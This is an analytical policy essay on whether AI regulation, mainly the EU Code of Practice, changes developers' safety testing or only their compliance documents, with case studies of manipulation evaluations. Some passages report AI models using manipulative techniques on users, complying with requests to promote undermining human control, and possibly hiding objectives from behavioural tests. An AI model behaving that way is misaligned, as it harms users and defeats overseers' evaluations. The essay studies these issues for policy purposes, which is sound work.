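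A common format could lead people to look for more kinds of harm, but only indirectly, because an empty space beside "harmful manipulation" is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a long report. This works only for hazards listed on the form. Christoph would standardise the reports and let developers choose their methods, since different methods can find different risks. This seems right, though a company with an unusual method would probably still have to explain more. As of February 2026, Christoph found that evaluation methods were advancing faster than the standards needed to compare results, and that qualified evaluators were scarce.

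### Keeping guidance up to date

Supporters of guidance also argue that regulators can revise it faster than a statute. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, so that providers could plan ahead. Emergency updates would be possible but very rare, and the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments in the meantime.

Two years is a long time in AI, and reviewing guidance that often isn't obviously faster than legislating. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. Postponing deadlines, as that amendment did, is easier than agreeing on new tests, but the comparison suggests that guidance gains most of its speed from something other than regular reviews.

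The Code's references to the "state of the art" are more promising. Signatories commit to evaluation methods that meet at least that standard, so the minimum can rise as methods improve, without anyone redrafting the text. Campos thought that if researchers developed a good new method, the AI Office might ask companies to use it within eight to twelve months. The Code's preamble also recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, which should reduce the risk of tying companies to old tests.

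But somebody at the AI Office has to notice the new method. The chairs worried that its staff faced so many urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI. They recommended a foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. Christoph noted that aviation and drug regulators use reports of accidents and side effects to revise their testing requirements, but that no system existed for using AI incident reports this way.

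The state-of-the-art requirement is also likely to improve tests for known risks sooner than it adds tests for new ones. A better test for cyber offence can become the expected method within months, while the list of four specified risks stays the same until the next review. Until then, providers must identify other systemic risks themselves, so the least careful company again partly decides what the duty means.

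### What companies had changed by June 2026

The 2026 index uses evidence up to 3 June, before enforcement began. The institute lists the Code's measures beside each company's practices as context for its expert graders, so the index does not test compliance. But it shows how the risks named in the companies' published frameworks changed after the November comparison.

| Company | November 2025 | June 2026 |
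|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN and autonomous AI research; cyber under evaluation | Separate compliance framework covers all four specified risks |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | No change |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | No change |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological | Loss of control added |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | No change |
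| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | No published framework |
| Mistral | Not included | No published framework |

Two of the five companies with frameworks had moved towards the Code's list. Anthropic's new document follows the four specified risks so closely that the Code very probably influenced it, but it also defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that match California's SB 53. Meta added loss of control even though it had refused to sign the Code. It still had to comply with the AI Act, so its change is better evidence for the effect of legal duties on what companies cover than for the effect of the Code. The final Code also cannot explain all the older frameworks, since the March edition of METR's (2025) comparison already discussed those of Magic, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA.

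There is poor evidence that the Code raised the minimum among weaker companies. The European Commission (2025) listed Mistral as a signatory, but Mistral came last in the 2026 index and had not published a framework. xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, fell from fourth place to seventh, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. When the institute released its previous index, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that the top companies were already widening their lead.

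It may have been too early to see an effect, because the Commission's leniency period for signatories had not yet ended. Published documents may also understate what companies do. CSET notes that signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only in limited circumstances, so Mistral could have had a framework that outsiders never saw.

Meanwhile, the 2026 index reports that leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

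Supporters of guidance have a good reply to the objection that the Code only records existing practice. Leading companies can abandon good practices when competition gets harder, and a written minimum backed by fines makes that more costly. This reply is stronger for testing than for pausing a release, because signatories must evaluate all four specified risks but can decide for themselves what level of risk is too high to release a model.

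## The view that guidance changes documents more than tests

Sceptics doubt that guidance changes what testers do, unlike those who think it narrows testing and those who think it widens it. When a regulator names a risk, the sceptics expect the company's lawyers and policy staff to write a new heading, a definition and a table of risk levels, while the evaluation team runs the tests it had already planned.

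Guidance can change a developer's documents without changing its tests, even when the developer acts in good faith. The leading developers already tested for much of what the Code lists, so for them compliance may largely mean describing existing work in the regulator's vocabulary. When Anthropic published a compliance document in December 2025, it described much of the content as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". A developer that tests very little could also copy that vocabulary without running the tests.

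### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of how an organisation's paperwork can differ from its actual work. They argued that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the job. An organisation without them looks irresponsible and may lose funding or legal protection. But these procedures often get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may expect contradictory ones.

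Meyer and Rowan thought that many organisations in this position keep the formal structure for outsiders to see and let staff work much as they think best, rather than dropping the procedures or rebuilding their work around them. Sociologists call this decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, describe goals vaguely and avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between the formal structure and the work. In schools, which Meyer and Rowan also studied, administrators checked that teachers held the right certificates and that pupils sat in the right grade, but seldom looked at what anyone taught or learned.

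Decoupling overlaps with the symbolic compliance that Edelman described, though either can occur alone. For example, an employer might faithfully run a grievance procedure that does nothing to reduce discrimination, which would be symbolic compliance without decoupling. Decoupling can also be beneficial, as when a teacher who quietly ignores a foolish rule may teach better.

AI developers are tempted to change documents rather than tests partly because documents take less time. A lawyer can draft a definition of a new risk in an afternoon, but a good test for it may take many months. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but that the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

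Templates make the document even easier to produce. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample text based mainly on the Code, with blanks for the developer to fill in. METR warns that it does not believe the example is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that only filled in the blanks would have a document with most of the expected headings, but by METR's assessment the document would fall short of the state-of-the-art framework that the Code commits signatories to.

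In the multitask model, guidance would then reward a third activity, writing. Listed and unlisted testing would both stay the same if lawyers did all the writing, but both could fall if evaluators had to help.

### The paired frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one public document for regulators and another for their own purposes, so readers can compare what the law led them to write with what they wrote voluntarily.

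Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. The framework is for complying with that law and other legal duties, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, leaves any legal requirements that go beyond it to "separate documents".

OpenAI followed in May with its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is meant to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI therefore has at least three documents, including the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach, dates from 2023 and was last updated in 2025, according to OpenAI's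 *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026).

| | Purpose | Risks covered | Thresholds | Models in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 and other legal duties | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation | Capability tiers | Frontier models |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Voluntary policy on catastrophic risk | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Described in words, with no fixed set of tests | All public models and some internal ones |
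| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Baseline legal requirements | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Models that meet the Californian or EU definition, mainly those released externally |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's own approach, which can go beyond the law | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence, AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Does not depend on a legal computing threshold |

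Anthropic kept some risks in its compliance framework, which is written for regulators, after removing them from the voluntary policy that guides its staff. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic calls the voluntary policy its "internal guidebook". The compliance framework named nuclear, radiological and cyber threats in December 2025. About two months later, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with references to cyber operations, which the old version had listed only as under assessment. GovAI noted that Anthropic gave no reason and suggested that the company may no longer have thought these risks likely to be catastrophic.

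Decoupling would produce this sort of gap, but the gap doesn't show that Anthropic stopped testing for these risks. On the same page, the company lists cybersecurity among the areas it studies outside the policy. Publishing a framework on cyber offence and then running no cyber tests would also expose it to legal risk.

OpenAI's two documents fit together more closely. For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework, the compliance document, repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds with few changes, so one set of tests can serve both. The compliance document's definition of harm covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is hard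 to see which test the new definition would alter, since the tiers for these risks barely changed, although a lower bar ought to bring more scenarios into testing.

OpenAI is more tentative about risks that are on the Code's list but not in the Preparedness Framework. It calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, and its approach to harmful manipulation is exploratory too. Its upper CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to obtain. These reasons are sensible, but the document still gives more detail on risks that OpenAI already tracked than on those the Code added, as the sceptics would expect.

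It is less clear how many documents other developers keep. METR counted one safety policy each for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, but it was comparing safety policies and had no reason to count separate legal documents. Signatories of the Code must supply a framework to the AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), so Mistral may have one that it has not published. The evidence for a pattern of paired documents therefore comes from two companies.

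### Why a company might want two documents

The generous explanation is that a separate compliance document protects internal safety work from lawyers. Since California can fine developers that do not follow their frameworks, a company with a single document would have good reason to delete any goal it might miss. A company with two can keep its ambitious goals in the internal document, where missing one would be embarrassing but would not lead to a fine.

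Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals under its voluntary policy, shows how this can work. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It said it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, an admission few lawyers would approve in a document backed by fines. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company then built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bug bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), and met the goal in October.

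Anthropic assessed its own work here, but it did build a new way of testing its safeguards, prompted by a document that no regulator had asked for. The episode therefore supports both the generous explanation of paired documents and the view that regulators' guidance isn't what changes tests.

A less generous explanation is that having two documents lets a company satisfy a regulator about risks that its own decision-makers rarely discuss. The wording of the Frontier Governance Framework gives some grounds for suspicion. It puts OpenAI's legal department in charge of updates, including deciding which are necessary. It says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and may run lighter evaluations "from time to time". It commits OpenAI to a set of evaluations before deployment but names none of them, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had skipped one.

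The voluntary documents have a different weakness. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so readers have to trust the company. Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026, though not all of them loosened the policy. According to Anthropic's list of changes, one let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. The worst outcome would be for strict requirements to appear only in documents that nobody can enforce.

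Each explanation probably fits some risks better than others. For biological weapons and cyber offence, OpenAI's staff would have to make a deliberate effort to keep the compliance document separate from the real tests, because both frameworks use nearly the same thresholds. The compliance document also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI governs deployment. Decoupling is easier for a risk that appears only in the compliance document. But decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense requires a gap between a document and the work, which nobody can establish by showing that OpenAI keeps two documents or by comparing them.

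### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the published frameworks and the system cards that accompany new models. If a company adds nuclear risk to its framework and its next system card reports a test for that risk for the first time, that is fairly good evidence of a change in testing. Outsiders generally can't see how many people worked on a test, which tests the company ran but didn't report, or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

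The AI Office is better placed because it receives the full frameworks as well as the model reports. Critics should be careful with OpenAI's vaguer sentences, since the full version may be much more precise.

Some published thresholds refer to tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that xAI set a limit for biological and chemical risks, under which its model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. xAI measures this with an internal benchmark developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI's framework therefore includes a real test with a pass mark as well as written commitments, but nobody can judge how demanding the limit is without seeing the questions.

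Anthropic has gone further than most in describing how others may check its work. Under its voluntary policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, notes each redaction, and shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. It must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its main procedures. This check excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without assessing whether the tests in them were any good.

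Outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this is partly because most frameworks are new, little information is public and standardised audits are lacking.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes between satisfying a law, which a provider may do with documents and its own assurances, and giving outsiders a way to check the underlying claim. Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 laws, recommendations and voluntary frameworks by comparing the access that each one's evidence assumes with the access that independent evaluators usually have. They judged that structured access could close the gap for Article 55, but that SB 53 presumes access that evaluators don't currently have. The ratings depend on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu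 acknowledge, and on voluntary access arrangements from 2024 and 2025.

Seth and Sankarapu's more important argument is that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that hides an objective during testing from one that has no hidden objective. A developer might therefore run every test on the list, report the results honestly and still publish a safety claim that the tests cannot support. So sceptics can be right that a document overstates what a company knows, even if the company did change its tests. Seth and Sankarapu think, however, that behavioural tests are often adequate for ordinary capabilities and for bias.

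### What the three views predict

Evidence from AI and older fields can help decide between the views if it bears on questions where they disagree. A rise in total testing would count against the sceptics, who expect little change, but it would not show whether guidance narrows or widens testing, because people on both sides of that question expect a rise. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be developers responding to a newly listed risk with new evaluations that have a method and a result, rather than putting old tests under new headings.

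Tests for risks that guidance doesn't list are the best evidence on whether guidance narrows testing, since only people who think it does expect it to draw effort away from those tests. The order in which policies and tests appear is weaker evidence, because even a diligent company can write a policy faster than it can build a test. An early policy therefore means little unless the tests still haven't appeared a year or two later.

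| Question | Guidance narrows testing | Guidance widens testing | Guidance mostly changes documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a newly listed risk gain real tests? | Yes | Yes, especially at companies that tested little | Seldom; companies describe or relabel existing tests |
| Do unlisted risks lose tests? | Yes, where both kinds of testing need the same staff, computing power or time | No; they may gain from shared tools and bigger budgets | No, unless testers have to write the documents |
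| Does total testing rise? | Usually, while its range shrinks | Yes, and its range grows | Little or not at all |
| Do documents change before tests do? | Often, but tests for listed risks soon follow | Often, but tests follow as companies build up capacity | Yes, and the tests may never follow |

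## Does a risk named in guidance get tested? Harmful manipulation and the EU Code

Of the four risks the Code specifies, harmful manipulation should show the Code's influence most clearly. Leading companies were testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks before any regulator asked them to, so a new test for either is weak evidence that guidance had an effect. Far fewer had addressed manipulation. Only two of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 named it, and earlier that year OpenAI had stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tracked. If companies test for a risk because a regulator has named it, manipulation tests should have appeared or improved after July 2025.

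### OpenAI drops persuasion while experts draft the Code

In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it chose which dangerous capabilities to test for. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would track a capability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Five more, including nuclear and radiological threats, went into a research category for which OpenAI planned to develop tests.

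OpenAI put persuasion in neither group. It said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. It did not say which criterion persuasion had failed. Persuasion may plausibly have failed the last one, since propaganda tends to work slowly and a society can sometimes recover from it. It may also have failed on measurability. OpenAI did have at least one relevant test, a game called MakeMeSay that xAI later adopted, but winning that game is very different from swinging an election.

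The experts writing the Code were well advanced by then. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) had set a 30 March deadline for comments, and the chairs were holding workshops with providers. July 2025 is therefore an imprecise starting date, since a company that attended the workshops could have begun preparing months earlier, or argued against whatever it disliked.

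The same draft explains why the Code doesn't specify a manipulation test. It aims to avoid unnecessary proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the harm, because companies can satisfy a proxy without reducing the harm. The draft also cautions against expecting key performance indicators in the final version. A provider would learn from the Code that it had to assess a risk, but would choose the test itself.

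### Measure 4.1 and the demand for measurable tiers

In the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define harmful manipulation broadly, as the risk of enabling someone to strategically distort people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. They single out conversations that run over several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition therefore covers both a network of fake accounts that spreads lies before an election and a chatbot that tries to manipulate one finance minister over a month.

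Under Measure 4.1, a company decides whether each risk is acceptable by defining tiers, which are levels of danger described in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, so the company has to describe in advance what a more dangerous model would look like. The company then explains how it will use the tiers and why that keeps the risk acceptable. When it applies them, it leaves a safety margin in case, for example, its tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

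The measure lets a signatory use other criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, unless the risk is one of the four that the Code specifies. A signatory that considers discrimination too diffuse for tiers can therefore use other criteria for it, but can't do the same for manipulation, which is one of the four.

This is demanding, because there is no agreed scale for manipulation. Suppose a company decided that a model reached the next tier once it changed the minds of 20% more people than a leaflet did. The company could measure that with enough volunteers, but it would be much harder to say how a change of opinion in a paid online study relates to a distorted election. The Code's glossary does not define "measurable", so a company could meet the requirement with a number that has little to do with the harm. The drafters had hoped to avoid this problem by leaving out proxies.

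### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again in May 2026, in its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Much of the document's wording comes from the Code. It defines cyber offence and CBRN risk almost exactly as the Code does, and its definition of harmful manipulation borrows the phrase "strategic distortion". But it sets no risk tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than evaluating the model beforehand. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three listed risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

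That is close to the position OpenAI took in April 2025, when it left persuasion to usage rules and misuse investigations. The later document adds a heading and a definition, but no new manipulation test. This is probably the best example so far of what the sceptics predicted.

OpenAI still has a decent case for monitoring. The harm from an influence operation depends on how many fake accounts somebody runs, who follows them and how quickly platforms remove them. Mediocre propaganda that reaches enough people might do more damage than brilliant propaganda that nobody reads. A tester questioning a model before release can't see any of these factors.

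The case for relying on monitoring is weaker for manipulation within a conversation, which experimenters can study before release by having volunteers talk to the model. OpenAI's definition gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. It does not mention high-stakes decision-makers or long conversations, which are both in the Code's definition. Intentionally or not, OpenAI's definition focuses on the part of the risk that monitoring handles best. Monitoring also starts too late to inform the decision in Measure 4.1 about whether to release the model.

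Outsiders can't conclude from this that OpenAI has failed to follow Measure 4.1, because the fuller framework that the AI Office receives may contain tiers for manipulation. That would be a little surprising, though, because OpenAI published its tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which seem more sensitive.

The AI Office appears to want companies to monitor models after release as well as evaluate them beforehand. It discusses the Code with the companies that signed it in the Signatory Taskforce, which met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the Office explained how studying a model's use after release can support risk assessment and complement earlier evaluations. The Office has therefore not accepted monitoring as a replacement for evaluation, but CADE's account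 does not mention manipulation, so this was not a ruling on OpenAI's approach.

The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer accept more risk than it otherwise would because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. OpenAI's clause, in place since April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, check that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Such clauses could weaken the effect of a manipulation test, because many models can already write persuasive text and a developer whose model did badly could usually cite a competitor's.

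Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework did not mention harmful manipulation, but by 23 July 2026 its Transparency Hub listed it among the risks the framework covers. The announcement may have been incomplete. If Anthropic did add the risk later, the Code is the most likely reason, because California's SB 53, the other main law behind the framework, does not include manipulation in its definition of catastrophic risk.

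The framework at least uses capability tiers, as Measure 4.1 calls for. Elsewhere on the Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists election integrity among the subjects it studies outside its voluntary policy, so some of the work now described as manipulation testing could have begun before it was called that. Frameworks don't show what either company has tested, but Google and xAI have published results.

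### Google's experiments with volunteers

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code came out. A model would cross the new threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to reasonably lead to severe harm. Two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described how the company had tested its newest model against this threshold.

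The main test was an experiment with 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Google asked them for their views on a topic. Then 421 discussed it with a Gemini model, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use but didn't have to. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against. Afterwards, Google asked for everyone's views again and recorded whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

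Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models. Neither came near the alert threshold, the point at which Google would examine more closely whether a model might soon become dangerous.

The comparison with flashcards is informative, but it does not isolate the effect of manipulation. A chatbot that answered people's doubts honestly might also outperform flashcards, because it can respond to what people say.

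The comparison between models could have missed a noticeable increase in persuasiveness from the older model to the newer one. If Google divided the 421 people evenly, about 210 talked to each model. If around half of them would sign a petition, the smallest difference that a study of this size would detect four times out of five is roughly 2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 / 210), or 14 percentage points. This limitation matters more for anyone who wants to know whether manipulation is getting worse than for the release decision, which depended on how far the model was from the threshold.

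Google also measured how often the model tried to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeded. A second chatbot played a user who had a decision to make, and an automated system looked for manipulative techniques in these dialogues and in the conversations from the human experiment. Gemini 3 Pro used such techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when simply asked to help the user decide. Google saw no sign that this made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look into further safeguards. Because the threshold concerns deliberate misuse, Google based its release decision mainly on the human experiment.

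Outside evaluators ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Their own classifier found few overtly harmful responses.

This evidence counts against the sceptics because it includes a method, a comparison group and a result that Google could have found inconvenient. But it is harder to say that the Code was responsible for the test. Google based its account of the risk and its list of manipulative techniques on a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which separates the harm of being manipulated from the harms that follow, such as lost money or a weakened democracy. So the research behind the test was under way more than a year before the final Code came out.

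The research does not explain the timing, however. Google updated its framework in February 2025, when the 2024 paper was already available, but did not add manipulation until September. The Code may have prompted the addition, or models may have become more persuasive, or the researchers may finally have had a test they trusted. Google DeepMind credited its collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions, and "evolving best practices", which could easily include the Code. Most likely, Google's own research determined the test's design, and the Code gave the company one more reason to attach a threshold to it.

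In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said that it bases its manipulation testing on these evaluations. Endigest, an automated blog-summary service that warns it can make mistakes, reports that the research behind them consisted of nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The models were least effective on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another. If that is right, no single test can show how manipulative a model is in general. A company would need separate experiments for money, medicine and politics, which would be expensive.

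Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, introduced a lower set of thresholds to catch significant risks before they become severe. These cover CBRN threats, automated AI research and misalignment, but not yet manipulation or cyber offence. Google says it may add more thresholds as it understands the threats better.

### xAI's codeword game

xAI has published a much simpler test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, harmful manipulation has its own heading beside CBRN and cybersecurity, with one result under it, from MakeMeSay. In this game, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword. The attacker may not use the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word, or if fifteen turns go by without success. xAI used an older, smaller model, Grok 3 Mini, as the target and turned off its ability to reason before answering.

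Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games of MakeMeSay, compared with 13% for its predecessor, Grok 4. xAI calls the game "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark" and concludes that a model that plays it badly does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

This inference would be sound if the game required the same skill as harmful manipulation, only less of it. The game resembles the Code's definition in that it runs over several turns and the target doesn't know what the attacker wants, but the target is a chatbot and nobody's beliefs change. A model that is poor at steering a conversation towards the word "umbrella" could still be very good at convincing a lonely person to distrust their doctor. The finding that persuasiveness in one area does not predict persuasiveness in another weakens the inference further, if it holds up.

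The test differs from the product in a second way, because xAI ran its manipulation test only on Grok 4.20 as a single agent, while people can also use it as several agents working together. The Code says that testing should match how people are expected to use the model. It also calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, and a benchmark that the developer itself considers particularly simple is hard to describe that way. xAI may have given the AI Office more in its confidential model report, which must include all relevant results.

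Counting only the tests xAI lists under "manipulation" would understate what it has done, because some of its other tests also bear on manipulation. Its measures of dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are in the chapter on loss of control. In one automated audit, Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions in 2% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. Somebody worried about distorted beliefs would probably learn more from this audit than from the codeword game.

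xAI's case does not fit the sceptics' expectation that documents change first. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found only malicious use and loss of control among the risks in xAI's published framework, so the company was reporting a manipulation test without naming manipulation as a separate risk there. Whether the Code prompted the test is unclear. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter and had a reason to cover all four risks. But MakeMeSay already existed and costs little to run, and since the card also gives a score for Grok 4, xAI may have been using it for some time.

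### A different question gives a different ranking

Outside researchers have tested manipulation differently, by checking whether a model agrees to try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, follows up on results from August 2025. In those results, the four models tested, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly always attempted to persuade when asked to argue for a controversial position or a conspiracy theory. They did so less often on plainly harmful topics, but the model that tried least often still did so in about a quarter of cases.

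Newer models from the same companies diverged. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful topics. They also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracies or the undermining of human control, which earlier models had hardly ever refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder.

The model that had been through Google's elaborate experiment was the most compliant of the three, and one of the two that improved came from OpenAI, which later expressed a preference for monitoring. Google's experiment measured how far the model could change people's minds when told to, and refusals would not have helped measure that. A model could also refuse almost everything in the FAR.AI test and still be dangerously persuasive if someone found a way around its refusals.

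The two results imply that a company can test carefully for a risk the Code names and still miss a weakness that another test of the same risk would find. Listing "harmful manipulation" does not specify which of these tests to use, and a compliance team that needs only one result has little reason to ask for both.

The improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic is also hard to credit to the Code. Both companies had commercial reasons to train their models to refuse requests to promote mass murder, which is ordinary safety work, and the earlier findings may have embarrassed them into doing it.

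### Why benchmark counts mislead

A quicker way to look for an answer is to count the existing test questions that concern manipulation. *Bench-2-CoP*, an August 2025 paper on the mismatch between benchmarks and the EU's rules, did this for all four specified risks. It sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. Of the questions relevant to the Code, 61.6% concerned hallucination. Coverage was 88.2% for manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control.

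On that figure, manipulation would be the best-tested risk in the Code, which is plainly wrong. The figure is so high because *Bench-2-CoP* counts questions about two other categories towards manipulation. These are a tendency to hallucinate or produce misinformation, and discriminatory bias, both of which Samwald and colleagues list among the possible sources of systemic risk. This has some logic, since false statements and prejudice can distort what people believe. But a question about the capital of Australia can then count as coverage of a risk that the Code defines as *strategic* distortion.

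Models that are better at manipulation may even score better on hallucination questions. A model that often gets facts wrong is easy to catch out and probably manipulates people poorly. A model that knows everything would score perfectly on a test of factual accuracy, but it could still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. If a company submitted such a score as its evidence on manipulation, the AI Office would learn almost nothing about that risk.

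The low figure for loss of control needs care for a different reason, which is that it covers only public benchmarks. A count of benchmark questions leaves out Google's experiment with 610 people, red-teaming exercises, and the automated audits in which xAI puts Grok into situations that might lead it to sabotage its operator. The count describes the tests available to a company that builds none of its own. It therefore gives reason for concern about smaller providers, which are the most likely to rely on public benchmarks, but it is a poor guide to what Google or Anthropic does in private.

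Since September 2026, an open pipeline that groups 19 benchmarks by the Code's four risks has given smaller providers a more convenient starting point. It should help a provider that would otherwise have run no benchmark for one of the risks, and outsiders can use it to repeat a company's tests, which they can't do with a private benchmark. But the pipeline doesn't establish whether a benchmark filed under manipulation measures manipulation, and a provider with a score in every category may feel less need to check.

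## What happens to risks the list leaves out? Hiring audits and Chinese chatbot tests

The EU Code names manipulation as a risk but lets each company decide how to test for it. American hiring guidance and Chinese chatbot standards are much more specific. The American guidance gives a formula, and the Chinese documents set the number of test questions and the percentage of acceptable answers. If lists displace other testing, the effect should be easiest to find in these two cases, because anyone can see exactly what the lists omit. But an omission is evidence of displacement only if companies used to test for the omitted risk or would have done so without the list.

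### A rule of thumb from 1978

US law bans open discrimination in hiring. It also restricts practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another without good reason. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as the law firm NT Lakis recounts in *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

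The Guidelines include a screening test called the four-fifths rule. For each race, sex or ethnic group, an official calculates the share of applicants the employer selected, then divides it by the highest group's share. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.38 / 0.50, or 0.76, so the employer fails, though it would have passed if it had selected two more women.

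In March 1979 the agencies followed up with ninety official questions and answers. These describe the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for noticing serious gaps and deciding when to ask for more information, not as a legal definition of discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a gap too small to break the rule can still matter if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may mean little if it is based on small numbers.

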